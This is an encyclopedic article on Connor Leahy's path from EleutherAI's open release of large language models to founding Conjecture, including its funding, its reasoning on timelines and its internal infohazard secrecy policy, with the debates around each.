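# Connor Leahy's move from EleutherAI to Conjecture

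## Leahy's decisions on releasing language models, 2019 to early 2022

Connor Leahy is an AI researcher who co-founded EleutherAI and Conjecture. EleutherAI, which began in 2020 as a group of volunteers, built large language models and gave them away. Conjecture, a for-profit AI safety company that ran from 2022 to 2026, did not publish its models by default. Leahy already believed in his EleutherAI years that advanced AI could kill everyone, so a new concern about AI's dangers cannot explain his move to Conjecture.

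A large language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Training sets the values of its parameters, or weights, and the number of parameters is the usual measure of a model's size. In an open release, the developer publishes the weights so that anyone can download, run and alter the model. A company can instead keep the weights private and sell access to the model over the internet.

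People who worry about where AI is heading distinguish alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend, from capabilities research, which makes systems more powerful. They fear that someone will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks, before anyone knows how to align it. They call estimates of when AGI will arrive "timelines", and shortening timelines means bringing AGI closer. Releasing a model openly may shorten timelines and help people who want to misuse the model, but it also gives alignment researchers something to study.

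### The copy of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, announced a language model named GPT-2. It withheld the full version, which had about 1.5 billion parameters, and published one with 124 million. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) cited concerns about malicious use. The company's report on the episode, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), listed the misuses it had in mind, including fake news, impersonation in email and automated abuse on social media. OpenAI released two intermediate sizes in May and August, and the full model in November.

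Leahy was then a third-year computer science student at the Technical University of Munich. According to Wen's article for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, *A junior student cracked an incredible AI model on his own*, OpenAI's secrecy angered him, and he set out to build the full-size model himself. Over two months he spent about 200 hours on the project and 600 to 800 euros on preparing data and testing code. Training would have been the expensive part, but Google lent him its specialised AI chips, called TPUs, for free. It had a programme that lent them to researchers, and the staff gave him a generous supply when he mentioned that he was short of computing power. OpenAI had not disclosed every training setting, so he had to choose some himself. He also replaced the usual algorithm for adjusting the weights during training with one that used less memory, because he could not fit the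 usual one on the chips.

On 6 June 2019 Leahy announced the result in an essay of about 11,000 words, "GPT2, Counting Consciousness and the Curious Hacker", and planned to release the model on 1 July. According to Wen's summary, Leahy thought people should confront machine-written fake news and look for remedies rather than fear it.

Leahy revisited the reasoning in the essay and its sequels in 2021, in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 038*. He argued that people cannot check most of what they hear, so they rely on how many people they trust endorse it. This works only while it takes real effort to persuade a whole tribe, so it fails once software can fake those endorsements. He proposed that people cryptographically sign their posts, messages and videos so that readers could verify who stood behind a claim. On this view, holding back one model does nothing to fix the weakness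 in how a society decides whom to believe.

Leahy asked for counter-arguments in the essay and received many. An hour's conversation with OpenAI staff did not change his mind, but a talk with Buck Shlegeris did. Shlegeris was at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute at the time, a nonprofit that works on alignment. On 13 June Leahy published "The Hacker Learns to Trust", in which he said he would not release the model.

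By Leahy's account two years later in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 033*, the argument that persuaded him was that GPT-2 was probably harmless, that some later model would not be, and that researchers should work out how to handle disclosure before that model arrived. He still thought OpenAI had been wrong about GPT-2, but he regretted having shamed people for a reasonable worry about security.

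By then he also knew that his copy, despite having the same number of parameters as the original, performed worse than the small model OpenAI had already published. In *GPT2*, the public repository for his code, he warned under the name ConnorJL that he had been unable to replicate the original's full performance and did not know why. He therefore gave up little by not releasing the model, and some readers suspected that he was embarrassed by it and had chosen the most flattering way to back out.

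In a comment under his own post, however, Leahy replied that learning of the failure had made him more inclined to release the model, since most of the safety objections no longer applied. He added that someone might still have used the weights as a head start on a better model. He called his decision not to release it mostly symbolic, meant to show good faith for when somebody did succeed. It did not keep such models out of circulation for long. According to Solaiman and colleagues, students at Brown University published a similar one the same year, partly to demonstrate that they could.

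### EleutherAI and its models

GPT-3, which OpenAI described in mid-2020, had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. This time OpenAI kept the weights for good, selling access and giving Microsoft an exclusive licence, as VentureBeat's *Meet the people trying to replicate and open source OpenAI's GPT-3* reported. The model astonished Leahy. He told The Jim Rutt Show that OpenAI had hardly changed GPT-2's design and had mainly made it bigger, yet abilities such as translation had appeared without anyone engineering them.

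EleutherAI started with a joke Leahy made about building a language model. He made it on another researcher's server on Discord, a chat platform, and a friend replied that they should do it "unironically". EleutherAI dates its founding to July 2020, when Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao opened their own Discord server for people who wanted to replicate GPT-3 in the open. They first called the group LibreAI, then renamed it EleutherAI, from the Greek word for liberty.

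Leahy still had access to Google's TPUs from his GPT-2 project, and the volunteers began with those. OpenAI had not released the text it trained GPT-3 on, so the group spent months assembling its own collection, the Pile, which contained about 800 gigabytes of English text.

EleutherAI had access to too few TPUs to train a model of GPT-3's size. In December 2020 a cloud company, CoreWeave, offered the group GPUs, the graphics chips on which most AI training runs. Under the terms EleutherAI gave in its 2021 one-year retrospective, the volunteers would thank CoreWeave prominently, make a compressed, easier-to-run version of the model, and publish the weights. Neither side paid the other. Leahy told Rutt that EleutherAI refused cash donations on principle, to avoid odd incentives, and accepted only labour and computing power, which he valued in the millions.

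| Release | Date | Size | Share of GPT-3's 175 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile (dataset) | 1 January 2021 | about 800 GB of text | – |
| GPT-Neo | 21 March 2021 | 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters | larger model: about 1/65 |
| GPT-J-6B | 9 June 2021 | 6 billion parameters | about 1/29 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 9 February 2022 | 20 billion parameters | about 1/9 |

The dates of the last two come from noze's *GPT-NeoX and GPT-J*. The group thought so little of the GPT-Neo models that it left them on hard drives for months before publishing them. The response surprised the group, with more than 100,000 downloads by the time of the retrospective.

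One member, Ben Wang, did almost all the work on GPT-J. Training took about five weeks on Google's chips, and the model performed about as well as a GPT-3 model of similar size, according to InfoQ's *EleutherAI Open-Sources Six Billion Parameter GPT-3 Clone GPT-J* (2021). OpenAI had trained GPT-3 in several sizes, the largest with 175 billion parameters. By mid-2021 the volunteers had code that could train a model that large, but a worldwide shortage of GPUs held them up. The largest model they had trained by February 2022 was GPT-NeoX-20B, which was for a time the largest open-source language model in the world. It came out about a month before Conjecture's official founding date.

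### The case for release

EleutherAI explained its reasons most fully in *Why Release a Large Language Model*, a short post from June 2021. The post starts from a guess about where dangerous AI will come from. EleutherAI took seriously the possibility that the first AI to transform the world would be a scaled-up transformer, the type of network behind GPT-3, with no radically new ideas. That year, Leahy put the chance at 10 to 30 per cent.

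If that guess is right, GPT-3 is an early, weak example of the kind of AI to worry about, and safety researchers can learn from it while it is still harmless. EleutherAI inferred that GPT-3 was harmless, at least in the sense of not ending the world, because it had existed for a year without doing so.

Most researchers lacked access to the weights of large language models. OpenAI's customers could only send text in and get text back, but interpretability, the research that tries to explain what happens inside a neural network, requires the weights. Small models that a university could afford were a poor substitute, because some of the behaviour worth studying appears only at scale. EleutherAI cited the ability to pick up a task from a few examples. Leahy had run into this problem in his own work, and complained to Rutt that the phenomena he wanted to study were too messy in smaller models.

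Publishing a model's weights also gives them to bad actors, but EleutherAI argued that more than 99 per cent of the damage from GPT-3 was done when OpenAI published the paper, because the paper showed how simple such a model was to build. "The only secret was that it was possible," EleutherAI wrote in the post. OpenAI had estimated its lead over imitators at about six months at best, and EleutherAI could already list six other large models that companies and institutes had announced. It added that the most dangerous 1 per cent of actors are probably responsible for nearly all the harm from such technology, and it thought any attempt to keep the technology from them would be futile.

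That last step holds only if the most dangerous actors are also rich enough to train a model of their own. A later analysis, *Publication decisions for large language models*, suggests how much wealth matters. It estimates that if OpenAI had published its training code, Meta's 175-billion-parameter imitation of GPT-3 would have appeared about two weeks sooner, and GPT-NeoX-20B, another imitation, two months sooner, with a plausible range of one to six months. Secrecy barely slowed a large company, as EleutherAI had argued, but it did slow the volunteers, who needed a year and a half and donated hardware to reach a ninth of GPT-3's size. EleutherAI's further claim that if hobbyists could build such a model then "just about anyone can" looks too strong.

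The post's argument about disinformation followed Leahy's 2019 essays, which it cited. EleutherAI argued that language models were only the newest tool for attacking a society's shared sense of what is true, and that limiting access to them was security through obscurity. It compared them to Photoshop, which nobody had tried to ban, and suspected that companies selling access to a model they would not publish were making a show of safety while giving up little. OpenAI had conceded part of this argument in 2019, when Solaiman and colleagues wrote that obscurity was no longer a valid strategy for GPT-2 because motivated people could replicate the results.

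The post's arguments concern what people might do with a released model. It has little on timelines or on the possibility that free weights, code and data would draw more people into capabilities research. Around the time of GPT-NeoX-20B, a member of EleutherAI answered that concern on the group's behalf by arguing that its models lagged so far behind the best ones that they added very little to progress towards AGI. The member also argued that alignment methods that would carry over to AGI probably could not be developed without large models. After Leahy left for Conjecture, people still disagreed about whether the releases had done harm.

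EleutherAI said it would not release a model of truly unprecedented size, "say one quadrillion parameters", because no one could know what such a system might do. A quadrillion parameters is more than 5,000 times the size of GPT-3, and the post gives no threshold in between. The principle is clearer than the exact limit. EleutherAI would release what others had already built and the world had survived, but not something nobody had seen before. None of the group's models came near that size.

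Leahy's own statements from 2021 partly support this case and partly weaken it. He told The Jim Rutt Show that he had stopped trusting OpenAI after it turned commercial and many of the safety researchers he admired left. That helps to explain why he did not defer to OpenAI over GPT-3 as he had in 2019. But he also thought the most dangerous thing OpenAI had ever done was to tell the world that scaling worked, because anyone could now join the race by buying more chips. EleutherAI was spreading the same message and releasing working code. The group's 99 per cent argument is a partial defence, since OpenAI had already made the finding public.

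In July 2021, Leahy expected AGI within five to 15 years, and he told The Jim Rutt Show that humanity would be in deep trouble if it arrived before anyone had solved alignment. His day job at the time was at Aleph Alpha, a German start-up that planned to sell large models to European customers. He likened it to a European OpenAI with more openly commercial aims. On 3 February 2022, he again explained the reasons for releasing large models on The Gradient Podcast, in the episode *Connor Leahy on EleutherAI, Replicating GPT-2/GPT-3, AI Risk and Alignment* (2022). EleutherAI released GPT-NeoX-20B six days later.

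## Why Leahy founded Conjecture, and whether he thought EleutherAI a mistake

Four people worked at Conjecture by late 2021, before EleutherAI released GPT-NeoX-20B in February 2022, so some accounts put its start in 2021. Conjecture's *Our Story* gives March 2022 as the founding date, and the company counted from the same month when it reviewed its first eight months of work. Leahy (2024), in *Conjecture: 2 Years*, marked the second anniversary in mid-February, counting from when the team squeezed into a tiny co-working space in London. In April 2022 Leahy said the company had been in the making for close to a year. He was therefore planning it by about mid-2021, around the time he was defending open release and EleutherAI published its case for releasing large models.

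### The announcement

Conjecture (2022) introduced itself on 8 April 2022 as a start-up that aimed to scale up alignment research. Leahy founded it with Gabriel Alfour and Sid Black, another EleutherAI founder, and most of the early staff also came from EleutherAI. Its investors included the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Nat Friedman, Daniel Gross, Arthur Breitman, and Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe. Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed that November, also invested.

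Conjecture expected the first AGI to come from existing machine-learning methods, so it planned to work on aligning such systems, which researchers call prosaic alignment. It proposed thinking of models like GPT-3 as simulators, which can produce many characters and kinds of text, rather than as agents pursuing their own goals. It also wanted interpretability methods that would still work on models with many billions of parameters, such as training a language model to label what a network's neurons do. A more historical project would map approaches to alignment and look for ideas that researchers had dropped too early. Adam Shimi, previously an independent researcher, would run an incubator for newcomers with their own ideas.

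Much of this required large models, which Conjecture said it would train "without pushing the capabilities frontier". It would keep its work private by default and publish only after an internal review, mainly on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research.

Conjecture argued that a for-profit company with products on the market was the best option it had considered, because such a company could raise money quickly and spend it on any research it chose. Appealing to more investors would make it easier to pick ones who supported its mission, and safer to promise researchers several years to develop an idea. The founders kept complete control.

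### Leahy's reasons in 2022

The next day the company began taking questions on the forum LessWrong, in a thread that adamShimi (2022) opened as *AMA Conjecture, A New Alignment Startup*. Leahy answered most of them. The AI safety researcher Ethan Perez asked why Conjecture needed products. He said that donors in effective altruism, a movement that funds much of the work on AI risk, seemed to have plenty of money, while products take a lot of effort to build and profitable ones are especially likely to speed up a race between AI companies.

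Leahy replied that those donors had set stricter requirements and attached more conditions than the venture capitalists he had met. The founders wanted roughly ten million dollars or more at once. Charitable funders mostly gave small and medium grants, and were wary of an unproven team with slightly unusual ideas. FTX's charitable fund did not yet exist when the founders were starting out. Leahy wanted to reach a billion dollars as fast as possible while giving up as little control as possible, and he thought venture capital was the most likely way to do it.

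He made clear that this was a judgement about the market in 2022, not a principle. He wrote that Conjecture would change its strategy if donors offered $200 million a year for alignment work. He also said that the founders might well have chosen differently if their timelines had been longer and the investors more demanding.

Leahy's argument therefore relied heavily on short timelines. That summer he told Michaël Trazzi in a long podcast interview that no other organisation was fully committed to the possibility of AGI within five years. He thought even a 30 per cent chance of it was enough to decide what an organisation should do. A year earlier he had expected AGI in five to 15 years, so he had built the company around the near end of a range he already held.

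Perez also asked why the founders had not joined an existing laboratory, which would already have the models and the computing power. Leahy answered that their research ideas differed too much from everyone else's for them to join another organisation and ask for a team. He said that training their own models would let them run controlled experiments, such as testing whether an alignment technique still worked as models grew, and that thanks to EleutherAI they knew how to train them.

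He also wanted many attempts at the problem, as different from one another as possible. "If you need to roll high, roll many dice," he told Trazzi. He wrote in the thread that in five years Conjecture should be able to reliably turn a billion dollars into many teams of three to ten people, each trying something different.

Leahy also wanted a workplace where researchers could raise concerns about publishing a result without risking a job or a promotion. Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind paper, showed how to get more out of a given amount of computing power. Leahy told Trazzi he had heard that DeepMind's safety teams wanted to keep the result private and met a good deal of resistance from colleagues. He expected such concerns to come up often because he thought much alignment work makes models stronger, since a model that is better at doing what its users want is usually more capable.

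EleutherAI had run on volunteers and donated chips, whereas Conjecture offered salaries to match the biggest technology companies and advertised for engineers with supercomputing experience. In April, Leahy explained the move in terms of money, control and time, and did not complain about working with volunteers. In the summer he added that a for-profit company can hire more easily and sustain itself for longer. Being able to last longer matters less the more seriously one takes a five-year deadline.

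### What would stop investors or products from steering the company

The top-voted question in adamShimi's thread came from a user called Ofer, who quoted the website's description of Conjecture as "an artificial general intelligence company" dedicated to making AGI safe. Ofer asked how a new AGI company would avoid making the race worse and convince the others in it that it was not competing with them.

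Leahy conceded that the website was "overzealous" and said the company would change it. He wrote that Conjecture took AGI seriously but did not aim to bring it closer. He had no reliable way to prove this beyond saying so publicly and acting accordingly, and he invited suggestions. Ofer had also asked whether the safety community approved. Leahy replied that many of the people he consulted had been enthusiastic, especially about interpretability, while others had worried about the for-profit status, the research directions and the founders' history with EleutherAI. He considered approval useful but not decisive evidence, since a company that pursued only popular ideas would add nothing.

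He said more about products. Conjecture would sell subscriptions to business software built on its models. The teams building the software would be largely separate from the engineers who trained the models, so product work would take few people away from research. Conjecture would also ask many researchers about a product's risks before releasing it. Above all, he thought existing models were already good enough to support an almost unlimited number of profitable products. He described opportunities as "falling from the sky like candy", and thought a company could make money from existing models while leaving others to compete over more powerful ones.

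This is a reasonable answer to the charge that every AI product requires a better model, but Leahy's other comments in the same thread weaken it. He told Perez that keeping up with the pace of progress would be more than enough. When Perez asked how Conjecture differed from Redwood Research, a nonprofit alignment group, Leahy said that models close to the state of the art would help Conjecture make better products. Because the state of the art advances every year, a company that wants to stay close to it must keep training stronger models, even if it never trains the strongest. In *Our Story*, Conjecture later described itself as building a "suite of state of the art LLMs". This is a sales pitch and doesn't prove that the company led the field, but it suggests that Conjecture still wanted better models for its commercial work.

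Another user asked how soon the investors would want a profit. Leahy replied that they were looking for progress more than profitability, and that it would be unwise to settle on a main product yet because the technology was moving so fast. This gave the researchers some freedom, but it left open what the investors would count as progress, and a more capable model is the easiest kind of progress to show them.

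The strongest protection was the founders' control, which meant that no investor could order a change of direction, but Conjecture still needed money for salaries. In April Leahy expected a shortage of talent to hold the company back far more than anything else. By the summer he was telling Trazzi that he had people he wanted to hire, projects for them and managers to supervise them, but no money to pay them. A company in that position has to go back to investors or find customers, and either can ask for something in return, so the founders had the most freedom just after they had raised money.

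A user called Chinese Room asked what would keep Conjecture loyal to humanity's interests if it became the first to build an aligned AGI. Leahy thought anyone having an aligned AGI would be a tremendous win compared with anyone having a misaligned one. He admitted that no mechanism could bind him, but said he would gladly use one if it existed. Instead, he pointed to his record and pledged to remain in control of the company. Ofer asked whether he meant the pledge literally, whether the other founders would join it if their votes were needed to keep a majority, and whether Leahy could hand control to someone else. Leahy did not answer these questions.

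JenniferRM, who had worked on ethics for a blockchain project, doubted that alignment was the right goal, because an AI could be aligned with a psychotic dictator or the Devil. JenniferRM asked whether Conjecture was trying to find out if objective benevolence exists. Leahy called the question difficult and promised to answer it later. JenniferRM was pleased that he had not given a glib reply.

A nonprofit would not have removed these dangers. OpenAI had begun as one, and donors can withdraw their money as easily as investors can. Leahy's argument is strongest on speed, because in 2022 he could raise more money sooner from venture capitalists than from charities. It is less convincing about lasting freedom, since it depended on products bringing in money before the first investment ran out.

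### Whether EleutherAI had shortened timelines

The user Aay17ush remarked that keeping research private by default looked like the opposite of what EleutherAI did. Leahy called it "a bit of change" and defended both policies. He wrote that EleutherAI had never had a rule of releasing everything and had always weighed each publication. He still held EleutherAI's 2021 view that the real danger was people knowing such models were possible, so he expected the released weights to help alignment research more than they affected timelines. He said Conjecture might still publish a model in some cases, but making privacy the default would force it to think before publishing instead of trying to limit the damage afterwards.

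In April 2022, Leahy did not think EleutherAI had been a mistake. His claim that its openness was conditional fits the group's 2021 promise to hold back a model of truly unprecedented size, though that promise was never tested. His claim that the releases did more good than harm is harder to assess, because nobody had measured how much they helped safety research or how much they affected timelines.

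The critics argued that EleutherAI had supplied the field with data, code and enthusiasm when safety researchers needed it to slow down. The argument continued in the comments on Trazzi's interview, where one person speculated about Leahy's desire for status and then withdrew the remark. Another asked whether people in the safety community might harm humanity's chances by founding AGI companies or spreading capabilities on their own initiative. Trazzi replied that Conjecture was not an AGI company in that sense, that everyone he had met there cared deeply about alignment, and that its founders had consulted others first.

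Trazzi attributed EleutherAI mostly to momentum. Leahy had copied GPT-2 and had access to a lot of computing power, so GPT-3 was the obvious next thing to try. Nobody expected the Discord server to attract thousands of people. Trazzi asked what the leaders could have done once volunteers had worked for months on an open model, and whether they were supposed to delete the server. A commenter thought this eloquently described a general way that people drift into catastrophic risks. Both can be right, because continuing may have been harmful even if stopping was hard.

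Trazzi then tried to quantify EleutherAI's effects. His unit was the harm done by publishing the GPT-3 paper, so −1 means as much harm as that publication did. For each effect, he gave a range that he thought was 80 per cent likely to contain the true value.

| Effect of EleutherAI | Trazzi's range |
|---|---|
| Publishing the Pile, which leading labs used for training | −0.4 to −0.1 |
| Making machine-learning researchers more interested in scaling | −0.1 to −0.025 |
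| Possible harm from future open models built on its work | −1 to −0.1 |
| Publishing GPT-J | −0.4 to 0.2 |
| Making machine-learning researchers more interested in alignment | 0.2 to 1 |
| Four of its five core members moving into alignment work | 0.25 to 1 |
| Making alignment researchers more interested in prosaic alignment | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Running a community where the two groups could learn from each other | 0.35 to 0.8 |
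| Total | −1 to 3.275 |

He concluded that EleutherAI was "plausibly net good". He had added up the ends of the ranges, though he acknowledged that probabilities do not work that way. This shortcut makes his result look less certain than his figures imply. If the eight errors were independent and roughly bell-shaped, the total would be positive, between about 0.3 and 2.

The main difficulty is the inputs, which are all guesses by someone who had just spent three hours talking to Leahy and many more editing the recording. Each also depends on what would have happened without EleutherAI. Another group might have built a dataset like the Pile a few months later. Leahy was already worried about AGI when he helped start EleutherAI, and might have gone into alignment anyway. Counting the founders' move to Conjecture as a benefit also assumes that Conjecture did some good.

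Even at face value, the figures give little support to open release. The three rows about things EleutherAI published or might make possible, the Pile, GPT-J and future open models, add up to between −1.8 and zero. All the clearly positive rows concern people: what they became interested in, whom they met and where they went to work. Trazzi noted that groups such as Redwood used EleutherAI's models to study how language models work, but he counted this benefit under GPT-J, where the middle of his range is still slightly below zero. On his numbers, the good EleutherAI did came from being a place where people talked about alignment. A defender of the releases could answer that the models drew people to the server and so deserve some of the credit.

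### Leahy's later view of open release

From 2023 Leahy campaigned to stop companies from building more powerful models at all, a much broader restriction than keeping their weights private. That March he signed an open letter asking every AI laboratory to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. By the autumn he was working with ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligent AI, to persuade governments to halt AGI development.

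EleutherAI's 2021 limit applied only to releasing models. The letter's limit applied to training them and was much lower, set at GPT-4, which OpenAI was already selling. This was a considerably stricter position, but it did not imply that GPT-J or GPT-NeoX-20B had been a mistake, since both were far weaker than GPT-4 and such a pause would have allowed them.

Leahy did not disown those models when he looked back on the company's origins. In *Conjecture: 2 Years*, he wrote of its "humble roots" in EleutherAI and the AI safety community. In *Our Story*, Conjecture praised EleutherAI as one of the earliest and most successful groups of its kind, credited it with the largest open models of their day, and said it had hosted early discussions of AI risk. Companies seldom criticise their founders' earlier work in front of customers, so these accounts are weak evidence about any private doubts.

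His interviews are uncertain evidence too. When a critic held a two-year-old podcast remark about the AGI race against him, Leahy replied that he thinks out loud on podcasts and often changes his mind (*All of Connor Leahy's Comments + Replies*).

EleutherAI continued without Leahy and became a nonprofit research institute in early 2023. It kept publishing models and data, and in 2025 its researchers addressed misuse in a project called Deep Ignorance. They filtered a model's training data to remove text that could help someone make biological weapons, so that people who downloaded the weights would find it harder to restore the missing knowledge.

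## Conjecture's infohazard policy

Leahy traced the policy to his time at EleutherAI. In the April 2022 question thread, he wrote that the group had struggled with infohazards, meaning true information whose spread could do harm, above all by shortening AI timelines. A community that works in public has few ways to keep a member's idea from spreading. He still thought EleutherAI had done "an astoundingly good job" of not releasing every discovery it made.

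Conjecture responded in part by keeping its models private by default. Leahy said the company would also write rules for its other work and ask outside alignment researchers whether to publish each piece. He wanted publishing to be a deliberate decision, but did not want to make it as hard as possible.

Others had also seen the need for an infohazard policy. The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy posted an appeal on LessWrong in 2020, "Needed: AI infohazard policy", and John Wentworth posted a set of privacy principles there on 27 July 2022. Both commented on Conjecture's draft, which the company published on 29 July.

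### The rules

Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) applied to employees, interns and collaborators. Conjecture published it so that outsiders could hold the company to account, organisations with similar rules could talk to each other more freely, and others could improve on the policy. It covered only information that might speed up progress towards AGI, and explicitly excluded information that would merely embarrass the company.

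Conjecture justified the rules with a probability calculation. If each person keeps a secret with probability p, and people leak independently of one another, then n people all keep it with probability pⁿ. The chance that 30 people all keep a secret is 74 per cent if each is 99 per cent reliable, 21 per cent if each is 95 per cent reliable, and 4 per cent if each is 90 per cent reliable. A company that tells everyone everything is therefore likely to leak. Telling only a short list of named people reduces the risk, since five people who are each 95 per cent reliable have a 77 per cent chance of all keeping the secret.

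| Level | Who may know | What it takes to move to the next level down |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Named individuals on a written list, always including the infohazard coordinator | Every project member and the coordinator agree |
| Private | Named groups, such as "Conjecture and Redwood" | Every project member agrees, and so does a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
| Public | Anyone | – |

Conjecture preferred to classify whole projects and code repositories because single ideas are hard to track, and it accepted that this would hide more than necessary. Each secret or private project had an access document listing who knew about it and which details they could discuss more widely. Even those details became private rather than public, and everyone who knew the secret had to agree to them in writing.

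Leahy, as coordinator, knew about every secret and private project. Alfour, Black and Shimi were next in line for the role, in that order. When a project began, Leahy and its lead chose its level together. Anyone could ask him to make a project secret, and he had to justify a refusal. Any new project that "could conceivably lead to capabilities progress" was to start as secret. This was stricter than Leahy's comment in April had suggested, since sharing such work now required a series of unanimous votes.

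Conjecture gave five examples of disclosures that staff should presume hazardous. Three were leaks of code, a technique or a specific theory that would help people train networks faster. The other two were revealing to outsiders that Conjecture had used a published technique to speed up training, and revealing that it was interested in doing so.

Drawing attention to an idea can be dangerous even if anyone can already read about it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this an attention hazard in *Information Hazards* (2011). Someone looking for a powerful idea has many to search through, and a hint about which ones matter saves them work. Leahy used the same reasoning when he complained that OpenAI had told the world scaling worked. This reasoning had supported releasing models at EleutherAI, because people already knew that scaling worked, but at Conjecture it supported keeping quiet about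 results that were not yet widely known.

Staff worked on a "need to know" basis. Ideally, people outside a secret project would not know how many such projects there were. Staff were to talk rather than write where possible, remember that Google Docs keeps old versions, and avoid bragging to romantic interests. If someone asked directly, they were to admit that they were following a secrecy policy and explain why.

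Conjecture's policy was to immediately fire anyone who deliberately leaked a secret, including senior leaders. Leahy would decide whether a leak was deliberate, and the people who knew the secret could see how he decided. If he was the suspect, Alfour would decide, possibly with outside help. Conjecture promised to be lenient about honest mistakes, especially in the first months, so that people would report them quickly.

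Employees signed non-disclosure agreements, but between organisations Conjecture relied mostly on reputation, because alignment was a small field and people would remember anyone who leaked. The rules were meant to prevent accidental leaks rather than espionage, and they worked only if people reported their own mistakes and Leahy judged fairly. Conjecture also recognised that secrecy could be lonely, since many of its staff were young immigrants who socialised mostly with colleagues. It considered adding a trusted friend to a secret project for emotional support, but did not promise to.

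### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, a Conjecture researcher on a public interpretability project finds that some layers of a language model settle into their final form early in training. The finding helps explain how the model works. It also suggests that developers could train a model with less compute if they stopped updating those layers once they had settled.

A Conjecture researcher who finds a theory that could lead to faster training first has to judge on her own whether it might be hazardous, and she should presume that it is. She tells her project lead or Leahy in person. Conjecture advised splitting off a secret project and leaving the rest public in a similar situation, so Leahy and the lead would probably do that. They write down who knows and move her notes to a restricted folder.

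She now wants an engineer to test the idea. She raises this with the lead, and then the other members can object. Leahy settles any objection. He can also veto a choice everyone else agrees on, but he is supposed to do so only if he has private information about the person. If a stranger at a conference describes the same idea to her, she may listen but not discuss her own work.

Suppose the saving turns out to be real, and the team wants to publish the interpretability result without the training trick. Every member and Leahy must first agree to make it private. Then every member must agree again, and most of the outside reviewers must approve. The engineer alone could stop publication at either vote. The reviewers would also have to learn the secret to judge it.

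The team could publish any part of the result that did not reveal the trick. There may be no such part here, because a reader who learns that some layers settle early could easily think to stop updating them. The finding would probably stay private. If the engineer found that the saving disappeared in large models, the case for publishing would be much stronger, but the team would still have to hold both votes.

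In a similar but public case in early 2023, Stanford researchers presented Hyena, a rival to the transformer that needed less computation for long texts, and credited interpretability research among their inspirations. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan (2023) recommended that researchers first show work with a high potential to advance AI capabilities to a few trusted people, and publish the rest widely. This is close to Conjecture's approach but requires fewer votes.

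The researchers whose opinions they collected disagreed. Nate Soares wanted a large interpretability community whose members shared results freely with each other but with no one else. Neel Nanda opposed secrecy because he wanted the field to grow by drawing in academics. He thought people should mostly avoid research that would be harmful to publish, and Stephen Casper also thought it was often better not to do such work. Conjecture's rules mainly determined who could know about a project and gave little guidance on whether to start it.

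### The dispute over the word

Two weeks before Conjecture published its policy, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022), in *Don't use 'infohazard' for collectively destructive info*, argued against using the word as the company did. He wanted to keep it for information that a person would rather not hear for their own sake, such as the ending of a novel they are reading. The genetic sequence of smallpox, by contrast, does not harm the person who reads it, but society is worse off if many people have it. He settled on "exfohazard" for this second kind. He worried that "infohazard" had picked up mystical connotations from the first kind and would carry them over to ordinary dangerous secrets.

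Bostrom, who coined the term "information hazard", defined it as a risk from spreading true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". His definition covers both the novel and the smallpox, so Conjecture was using the term for one part of what he meant. The company acknowledged both meanings in its policy and said which one it meant.

Some of Yudkowsky's readers wanted to keep Bostrom's term and find a new one for information that harms the person who learns it. Another reader pointed out that a broad definition lets a leader who has behaved badly call the evidence an infohazard, since its release would certainly harm someone. Conjecture's policy excluded reputational hazards, which was a good safeguard, at least on paper, because it denied managers that excuse.

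### Objections

A reader looking for help deciding which ideas to treat as dangerous found the policy "more of a process document". Apart from giving five examples, Conjecture left that judgement to the researcher, the project lead and Leahy. Two of the policy's rules were also in tension. A project that could conceivably advance capabilities had to start as secret, yet staff could freely discuss an idea if the chance of it doing so was very small and the idea helped alignment. Conjecture gave no figure for "very small".

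Conjecture's answer was to treat doubtful cases as secret and sort them out later, so a researcher needed only to notice a possible danger. It also promised to write better guidelines for choosing a level after a few months' trial. The version on its website, *Information Hazard Policy* (2022), contains neither this promise nor the guidelines. It also omits the names of the outside reviewers Conjecture had been considering, including Yudkowsky and Wentworth, although a later passage still refers to the list. It is therefore unclear whether the panel that was supposed to approve publication ever existed.

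In *Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes*, Beren Millidge (2023) made a broader case against secrecy. Millidge had worked at Conjecture, and described failures seen first-hand without naming the company. Millidge argued that people who believe they have a dangerous idea rarely check whether someone has already published it. Millidge had often heard of an idea that was supposedly too dangerous to share, then learned what it was and found that it had been in the literature for years, with mixed results. People also claim to have dangerous ideas too often, because the claim brings status and others can't refute it without examining the idea. Secrecy also lets leaders avoid questions by citing reasons they cannot reveal.

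Conjecture had anticipated some of this. It told staff that access to a secret was no sign of status and that a junior engineer might know things a senior one did not. It also recognised that most ideas are worth nothing unless shared, because they are useful only for informing other people's thinking. But a written rule cannot stop people from admiring those who know more, and Conjecture's chief executive knew the most.

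Millidge would call an idea infohazardous only with strong evidence that it advances capabilities more than a typical paper at a leading conference, works at scale, is not already known, and is irrelevant to safety. The invented finding about layers is relevant to safety, so the researcher could publish it under this standard, though Conjecture's rules would probably keep it private. An alignment researcher objected that a first step towards a new kind of AI might not work at scale, or at all, until someone had found the other steps. The objector also thought it could be sensible to withhold an idea if capabilities researchers were likely to publish it anyway before AGI arrived.

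The argument resumed when Noosphere89 (2023) shared the essay on LessWrong in *The problem with infohazards as a concept*. One reader objected that Millidge had attacked the overuse of the concept, not the concept itself. Others argued about how science advances. Millidge thought that progress comes from many people building on each other's work, so withholding results mainly slows alignment, the smaller and weaker field. A critic replied that a few people sometimes find a compact idea from which the rest follows with ordinary effort, and another gave Claude Shannon's theory of information as an example. If AGI depends on an idea of that kind, keeping it secret could delay AGI by years. Leahy's view of scaling puts him closer to the critics. But OpenAI had tested scaling at great expense, and an untested hunch is much less likely to matter.

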